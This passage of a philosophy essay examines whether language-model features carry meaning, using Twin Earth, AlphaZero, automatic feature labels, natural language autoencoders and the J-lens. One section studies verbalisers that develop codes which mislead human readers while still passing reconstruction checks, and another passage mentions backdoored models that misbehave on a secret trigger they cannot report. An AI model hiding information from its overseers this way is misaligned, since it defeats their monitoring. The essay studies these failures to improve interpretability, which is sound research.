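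Another reply, from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, is that a model's output might derive its meaning from the training text, much as a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because the machine preserves what the author wrote. But they point out that a model would learn the same weights, and give the same outputs, if the people who wrote its data spoke "English*", a language with English grammar but very different meanings. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to whether its text is intelligible in the language of its sources.

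That counts against Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. It can't show that the outputs are meaningless, because a photocopier also reproduces the marks in an English book, and the copy is still meaningful. Unlike a photocopier, a language model composes new sentences, so its defenders have to explain how borrowed words keep their meanings when nobody has put them in that order before.

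A better objection to purely causal accounts, from Hattangadi and Schoubye, is that every effect has a cause but few effects represent their causes. A carpet stain also has a dominant causal source, but it doesn't represent that source. So a feature's history matters only in combination with something else, such as how the network uses the feature.

Even if their whole argument succeeded, it would apply to the sentences that models produce, not to the models' internal states. A frog's fly-detecting state may represent flies even though nobody thinks the frog intends to communicate anything with it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of causal, informational, structural and functional theories of representation. They treat whether the models have minds, with beliefs, desires and intentions, as a separate question, and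 find the evidence on it inconclusive.

### Whether structure can reach the world

A text-only model might also represent things in the world by having internal states arranged the way those things are. Williams (2025) begins *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* with evidence of such arrangements. In one study he describes, older language models' activations for colour words were arranged like the colours themselves, to a modest but significant degree. But matching structures are easy to find. Distances among states of a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy by chance, and nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids.

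He therefore adds two conditions. The network's later processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and the network's success must depend on how closely those relations match the thing in question. There is some evidence on the first condition. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a single vector to a model's activations changed its answer from a country to its capital, both from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing". Adding it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

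The second condition requires us to say what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model's training determines which task it has. Training a model to predict text rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. In the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so meaning and truth affect which habits the training reinforces.

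His distinction gives some support to Butlin's third step, but human raters reward what they believe to be true. The further training therefore connects a model to the world only as well as its raters are connected to it, and would not correct a mistake they all shared. Training that rewards a model for writing a program that runs, or a robot for fetching the right sponge, would not depend on raters' opinions in this way.

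A model trained only on prediction might still represent real places as a step towards predicting what people say about them. Williams proposes testing this with cases where word statistics and geography differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. A researcher could adjust the activations in one layer to better fit either the real capitals or the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

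Chen and colleagues did about half of this. They moved two models' activations for cities away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. Williams notes that they did not compare this with a change to the word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had trained only on prediction. So a text-only model could represent the world by its structure, but nobody has yet shown that one does.

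### One set of weights on two planets

The theories differ most clearly if Twin Earth has its own engineers. Suppose the engineers on each planet train a language model only on texts from before 1750, when nobody knew what either liquid was made of. The two collections of texts match letter for letter, and both training runs start from the same seed. People on both planets then give the models' answers the same ratings, so the engineers end up with two identical files.

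The example works better for models than for people. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double could not be an exact copy of him, but two model files can be identical in every bit.

Each model has a feature that is active on text about rivers, rain and drinking. The two models match perfectly on every measure. The cosine similarity between the two features is 1, the tables of similarities are the same, and the identity map translates one model into the other. Steering has the same effects in both. A researcher on each planet labels the feature "water", and each label is correct in that planet's language.

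| Theory | "Water" in the output | The feature |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is internal role or structure | same meaning | same content |
| Chatbots borrow meanings from speakers | H₂O on Earth, XYZ on Twin Earth | differs, if it is the concept the chatbot ties to the word |
| Reference goes to the dominant causal source | H₂O on Earth, XYZ on Twin Earth | left open |
| Meaning requires intentions | no meaning on either planet | at most word statistics, the same on both |
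| Structure that contributes to success | not addressed | the same if success is prediction, perhaps different if it is truth |

The last row extends Williams's account to a case he does not discuss. If human ratings make truth the standard, the Earth model succeeds when its states fit facts about H₂O, and the other model succeeds when its states fit facts about XYZ. Butlin's view of language models that only predict text also gives the same result on both planets, because their features would represent the word "water" and not any liquid.

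Even if the words in the output refer to different liquids, the feature that helped produce them need not refer to different liquids too. When a person types "water", nerve signals move the fingers and so help produce a word that refers to H₂O, but nobody thinks the signals themselves refer to it. A feature that only makes the letters w-a-t-e-r more likely would be like those signals.

A feature could get its content from a word if it played the same role in the model as a concept plays in a person who uses the word. A feature for coffee would have to be active on other words and descriptions for coffee, contribute to inferences about it, and change its influence when users corrected the model. The "coff" feature in Llama is a poor candidate, whereas the one that responded to "espresso" and to coffee terms in German and Japanese is a better one. Many features don't correspond to any word,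 so they can't inherit a reference from one. Anything they represent must come from how training led the model to use them.

Even if no experiment on the two models could reveal such a difference, it would matter if someone copied the Earth model to Twin Earth. On a historical theory, the model's statement "this lake is full of water" would at first be false there, though everybody would accept it. Such hidden differences are unusual in practice, because people write about the distinctions they discover. A modern collection of Earth text contains "H₂O" many times, while its twin would contain "XYZ", so the two models would differ internally. Comparing activations can miss a difference in reference only where the people who wrote the data left no trace of it.

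### Counting concepts by where they began

In *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012), Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye proposed counting concepts by their origin rather than by what they refer to or what people believe about their referents. Someone introduces a concept, others pick it up, and every use that goes back to that introduction is a use of the same concept. People introduced the concepts of the morning star and the evening star separately, so they are two concepts of one planet. The two Oscars also have different concepts of water, because their communities introduced them independently.

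This rule, based on origin, can treat a feature as the same concept after further training when other rules would not. Suppose a developer trains a model on medical conversations, and the model's feature for inflammation drifts until the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is 0.6. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, the new direction would be a different feature. A rule based on role might also treat it as a new concept, since it now supports many new inferences. By origin, it is still the same concept because the later state grew out of the earlier one, much as a medical student's concept of inflammation grows out of a child's.

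Conversely, a direction might stay the same while further training gave it a new role. The same direction would then have carried two concepts, one after the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow a feature across copies of the model saved during training.

Whether separately trained models share concepts depends on what we count as a concept's origin. If the concept of coffee originated when people first had it, every model that picks it up from human text shares it with us. If each training run introduces its own concepts, no two separately trained models share any, however well their concepts match, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature isn't our concept of the bridge. Sainsbury and Tye wrote about people who learn from one another, but learning a word's use from millions of examples also seems closer to picking up a concept than to introducing one. The first answer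 is therefore more plausible for concepts that have a word.

A feature cannot take its meaning from the people who wrote the model's data if it tracks a regularity that no person has ever noticed. If two models each learned to track the same regularity of this kind, they would have introduced two concepts. But neither concept would be private in the philosophers' sense, because a person who learned it from one of the models would then have the same concept.

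### No community to defer to

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no human games or text. Nobody's words shaped its features, so the features can't get their meanings from people, and social externalism can't explain what they are about.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a simpler machine, a detector whose only output is a light that blinks at stop signs. The detector has no language, but it is connected to its surroundings because its training pictures came from real signs. A network trained on photographs of lakes would have a Twin Earth counterpart for the same reason. Externalism can therefore still apply to a system trained without language.

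A program that only plays games against itself is a purer case. Take noughts and crosses, and compare it with a game in which two players take turns to claim the numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The games look unrelated, but the numbers fit on a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In a 3×3 magic square of the numbers 1 to 9, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three of the numbers do. Each winning line in tic-tac-toe therefore matches a winning set in a game where players take turns picking numbers and try to get three that add up to 15. A network that learned either game by playing itself could have exactly the same weights, so an active feature might mean "one more in this row wins" or "one more number makes 15".

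It seems better to say that the feature has only the content that the two descriptions share, something like "one move from winning", because on a functional theory training rewarded nothing else. An externalist could say that the program's users decide what the feature means, but they had no part in training it, and one person might use the file to play the game on paper while another used it for sums. For systems like this, internal similarity does much to settle whether features have the same content, since the data has no connection to lakes, doctors or speakers.

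Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, suggest that the contents of AI systems, and the facts that determine those contents, may be partly unlike ours. A self-taught chess program is a natural place to look for alien content. If it has a concept that no player has thought of, people could learn that concept only from the program. Researchers have already tried to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

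## Putting a feature into words that people can use

If a grandmaster learns a concept from AlphaZero, the concept becomes shared. When a researcher labels a feature "coffee", everyone who reads the label already has the concept, so they learn from a correct label only that the feature carries a meaning they share. An incorrect description neither makes a concept shared nor identifies one that already is, but it can be just as easy to read and can pass the most common tests.

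### Automatic labels

A large dictionary has too many features to name by hand, so researchers have a language model propose a label for each feature from the passages that activate it most. They then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the procedure to Bills and colleagues, who automated it for single neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 20 new passages. If a model uses the label to sort 18 of the 20 correctly, the label scores 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

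Bills and colleagues acknowledged that this score can't distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. If every test passage about coffee shops contains the word "barista", then "coffee shops" and "the word barista" predict the same activity and get the same score. A researcher can tell them apart by testing a passage about a barista on a mountain hike, but only if they have already thought of the second label.

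*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper problem. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for the features of trained models.

The structure probably comes from the text. Even a network with random weights gives each token its own vector, so "river" produces similar activations wherever it occurs. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction for it, and the label "the word river" will then predict very well when the feature is active. But the network has learned nothing, so on a functional account the feature has no content for people to share.

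Researchers therefore need to compare a good score with the score for a random network. Other tests can distinguish trained networks from random ones when readability can't. For example, when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2, far fewer features reappeared with a new seed, although some of the descriptions still scored well.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A label is attached to a feature that a sparse autoencoder has already separated from the rest. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skip the dictionary and describe a whole activation in English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs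 about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If $V(h)$ is the description of activation $h$, and $R$ turns a description back into an activation, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the real activation. For the verbaliser, training samples several descriptions of one activation and makes the more successful ones more likely. Neither step involves a person or a correct answer about what the activation means.

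The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error in the rebuilt activations with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If each rebuilt activation is off by a squared distance of 0.1, the fraction is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Natural language autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

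People have learned new things from the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

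The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether this changed Claude's output. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description captured something that influences the rhyme, but perhaps not everything that does.

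### English words with a private meaning

The training objective doesn't require the verbaliser to use English words with their usual meanings. For example, if the activations come from stories in which a merchant sells either rope or lamps, the verbaliser could write "lamps" for rope and "rope" for lamps, and the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. It would then recover the activations perfectly, but the text would mislead every human reader.

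Such a code would not be a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because anyone could work it out by comparing the descriptions with the stories. But it could do more harm than gibberish, because readers would not suspect that the descriptions were in code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to prevent codes in two ways. Before the joint training, they train both halves on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser begins with sensible English. When they left this stage out of early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even though the reconstructions improved. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving away from its early way of writing. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities $p$ has moved from another set $q$:

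$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the verbaliser initially wrote "rope" with probability 0.9 and "lamps" with probability 0.1 in some context. If training swapped the two probabilities, the divergence would be about 1.76. If it only lowered "rope" to 0.8, the divergence would be about 0.04. The penalty is therefore much larger for a sudden swap than for a slight shift, which it hardly discourages. A large enough gain in reconstruction could outweigh the penalty in either case.

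After training, the researchers checked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. But a code based on the meanings of words could survive these changes. If the reconstructor has learned to treat "lamps" as meaning rope, it may do the same with *lampes*.

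In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a better test for such codes. He trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling the blanks in a fixed template, so he knew every fact behind every activation. He then trained verbalisers and reconstructors in the standard way. All five runs developed codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. In one case, the coded words filled a blank that the model had not yet reached when it produced the activation, so they could not have described what the activation contained.

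Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the same descriptions to a second reconstructor, which had never trained with that verbaliser. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to the second reconstructor being less accurate overall. This is the right kind of test for shared meaning, because a description is not in a common language if it works only for the reconstructor that trained with the verbaliser.

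He could remove the codes only by changing the model under study. During its training, he added simple linear readers and rewarded the model for keeping chosen facts easy for them to extract. In the small template worlds, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On the real language model Pythia-160M, they did so only 44 to 46 per cent of the time. This method requires someone to choose the facts in advance, so it can't help with a concept nobody has thought of.

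So far there is no good evidence of codes like these in the autoencoders that Anthropic released. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword descriptions from one of them. The rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1 per cent as far as swapping in another activation's description. This test has the same weakness as the French translation, but the more obvious fault in the released verbalisers is that their descriptions contain made-up details.

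### Picking out an activation without describing it

In 1966, the philosopher Keith Donnellan argued that a false description can still identify somebody. In his example, you can pick out a guest at a party as "the man drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water. Similarly, a false description of an activation can still work for a reconstructor, which needs only enough information to find the right activation.

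Šekrst and Geld apply this point to descriptions of what a state does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If we replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation. We could test the two claims against each other by changing the state, since they imply different effects.

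They accept that replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the reconstruction, and that steering with the difference between the two reconstructions changed the rhyme. But the evidence about the state's role came from the steering. A false description that produced the same reconstruction would have scored just as high.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether false claims lowered the score. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser named a historical record that the passage did not mention. General claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and false claims were usually related to the subject. When the researchers deleted one claim at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones. The pattern was noisy, though, and all these claims could be checked against the text Claude was reading, which is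 not possible for a claim that Claude was deciding to soften bad news.

Dingeto measured how much individual details matter in an autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions, changed each one to a false alternative, and recorded the fall in the reconstruction score $r$:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(\text{original description}) - r(\text{description with claim } c \text{ changed})$$

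On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Only about 2 per cent of the claims changed the score by more than 0.05. That is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed details at the same rate, the true share would still be only around 7 per cent.

One reason may be that the activations don't contain the details. Dingeto found that simple probes recovered the general subject of a text from the activations about three times as accurately as they recovered specific facts. The verbaliser has learned to write in a detailed style, so it supplies details whether or not the activation contains them.

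Denamganaï compared pairs of descriptions by testing which one brought the autoencoder's own reconstructor closer to the real activation. This test has an advantage over human readers, who never see that activation. In 40 conversations, he compared the verbaliser's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the verbaliser's came closer in all 320 comparisons. When he compared it with fluent descriptions that differed from it in a single false claim, it came closer only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

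The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 73 per cent. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbaliser's original description as true, although such descriptions contain some false claims. Even so, the gap between 320 wins out of 320 and a result close to chance is large. A description can be very good for finding the right activation among many but give little help in deciding which of two similar claims about that activation is true.

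Other evidence is more favourable. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations in the pattern "king" minus "man" plus "woman". They used the released autoencoders for four models, and none of these autoencoders had trained on combined activations. When they took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected fourth word, such as "queen", 80 to 87 per cent of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the activation for the third word, such as "woman", had never produced the fourth word alone, the combination did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

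At least for single common words, the verbaliser's output follows the structure of the space, which a lookup table of labels for familiar activations would not do. Its "queen" therefore seems to mean roughly what ours does. The experiment doesn't test claims about what an activation does in a computation, which Šekrst and Geld consider the weak point.

Researchers can also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage that used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

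The safest true description conveys almost no information. Denamganaï measures how informative a description is by $-\ln \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them and scores 0, while a description true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9. A useful description has to be both true and informative, and rewarding only one tends to sacrifice the other.

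Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstruction can keep improving while descriptions become less useful. With longer training, the descriptions got worse at indicating when a book was written and which method a model was using on a mathematics problem. For now, a theme that recurs in these descriptions is reasonable evidence that an activation concerns a concept people have, but a detail that appears only once is not.

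### New words

All these methods describe activations in existing English. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts and will need new words to communicate about them. These words would name either human concepts we want machines to learn or machine concepts we need to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues developed the idea later that year in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Their method works like this:

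1. Add a new word to a model's vocabulary, with a vector of its own.
2. Train only this vector, using examples in which requests that contain the word get replies with some property, such as flattery. All other weights stay fixed.
3. Ask the model what the word means.
4. Put the model's definition into a prompt in place of the word, and check whether the replies have the same property.

The last step is more demanding than rebuilding an activation because the model has to act on the definition, so a definition that only identified the new word would fail. If the model flatters the user as much when given the definition as it did when given the new word, the definition has captured at least that part of the word's use.

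But a definition that captures the feature for the model may not make sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. For a new word that made replies very short, one of these was "lack". A person asked for a "lack answer" would be puzzled. The fourth step therefore needs a human counterpart, in which people read the definition and use it to sort replies they have not seen before. If their sorting agrees with the model's use of the word, they have learned it.

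The experiments also mostly did the easier task of teaching the model new names for properties that people already have words for, such as flattery, wrong answers and length. To name something that only the model represents, researchers would have to start with the model's own states and find out what those states have in common, as Schut and colleagues did with chess.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

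Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. They took positions where its search had chosen one continuation and rejected another, and tried to find a direction in its activations that gives higher values along the chosen one. If the chosen continuation leads to the activation (4, 3) and the rejected one to (4, 1), the direction (0, 1) separates them because it gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

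Many directions can do this by accident, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They first tried to teach each one to a weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions where the candidate was especially strong, and kept it only if the student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also dropped a candidate if directions found in human games could account for it about as well as directions found in AlphaZero's own games.

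Four top grandmasters then took the lessons. They solved a set of positions, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The lessons consisted of positions and moves, so the players had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to the puzzles. We also can't be sure that a grandmaster who finds the right moves has learned AlphaZero's concept and not a different one that leads to the same moves in these positions. That doubt is no greater than it is for a child who has learned "dog" from examples, and testing either of them on more varied examples would reduce it.

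If the lessons worked, the concept was learnable before them but shared only afterwards. This matters because the arguments for publicity have different requirements. A concept is private in content only if no other thinker *could* have it, so a learnable concept is not private in this sense. Real disagreement requires both sides to already have the concept, so before the lessons a player could not have accepted or rejected a claim that used AlphaZero's concept.

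Whether a concept is learnable also depends on the learner. These grandmasters had decades of practice, and most people would learn nothing from the same positions. A concept too complex for any human could still pass from one network to another, as AlphaZero's concepts did when the weaker version learned them, so its complexity would not make it private to one system.

Another chess study from 2025 seems to suggest that a network's concepts move further from human ones in its deeper layers. The researchers examined a chess-playing transformer with 270 million weights. Probes detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The researchers concluded that representations become increasingly alien in the deeper layers.

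A less dramatic possibility is that the early layers use control of the centre to evaluate a position and the later layers need only the result, just as a person who has decided on a move may stop thinking about the reasons. The concept might also still be there in a form that those probes could not detect. We can't tell from low accuracy on about six familiar concepts what the deeper layers represent instead, or whether a player could learn it.

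### What a model can put into words

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can talk, so it may be able to report some of its own states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied such representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They begin by observing that people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. We can describe and reason about a plan for dinner, but not the processing that keeps us upright. According to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the Anthropic team drew on the theory of a global neuronal workspace and said they found reportable content in a band of the model's middle layers. Whether such a workspace would make a model conscious is a separate question from whether its contents are shared.

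The method for reading these states, called the J-lens, relies on how an activation influences what the model may say later. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, set out the mathematics. Let $h$ be the activation in question and $h_{\text{final}}$ an activation in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaged over many texts, the effect of a small change in the first on the second is

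$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right]$$

The last layer scores each word $w$ using a vector $u_w$. Apart from some rescaling, the direction in the earlier layer that favours $w$ is $d_w = J^{\top} u_w$. The lens ranks every word in the vocabulary by $d_w \cdot h$. For example, if the direction for "bridge" is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "soup" is (−0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) gives 5 for "bridge" and 0 for "soup". Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top-ranked words as those the model is ready to output, whether or not it does. Murphy and Brostow used directions of this kind when they transferred "elephant" from one model to another.

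A state that doesn't appear near the top of the lens's ranking could still have an ordinary meaning. The lens scores only single tokens, so it has no entry for "black hole". Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent a black hole, but the lens showed only "black", in eighth place, which would also fit black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would give the same sum.

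Their own method uses the top words as clues. The model proposes phrases that begin with those words. The method then derives a direction for each phrase and compares it with the activation. They tested it on five models with 2,400 sentences that hinted at an unstated phrase. With clues from the J-lens, the method ranked the right phrase in its top ten for an average of 36.6 per cent of sentences. A better lens raised this to 54.5 per cent. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2 and 98.8 per cent. So in most of the failures, the activation matched the phrase, but the model had not proposed it.

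In another example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, although one of them contained a contradiction. For that puzzle the method found "contradiction between the statements", and for the other it found "youngest person". The answers didn't show this difference, but every reader has the concept of a contradiction.

A model may also be unable to report something that another reader can extract from its activations and put into words. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period of old books. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts themselves. Its activations contained clues to these facts that it could not use well when asked. The facts are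 ordinary ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the texts alone.

Some states may be impossible for any verbaliser to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave when they encounter a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to report the trigger, even though mechanistic methods can detect it. Someone who found the trigger with those methods could write it down, so the limit is on what the model can report, not on what people can understand.

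AlphaZero is the extreme case because it can't put any of its concepts into words. If the grandmasters did learn some of these concepts, they learned them from its moves. In the same way, people might use well-chosen examples, and practice in applying the concept to new ones, to learn a concept that a language model can't put into words.
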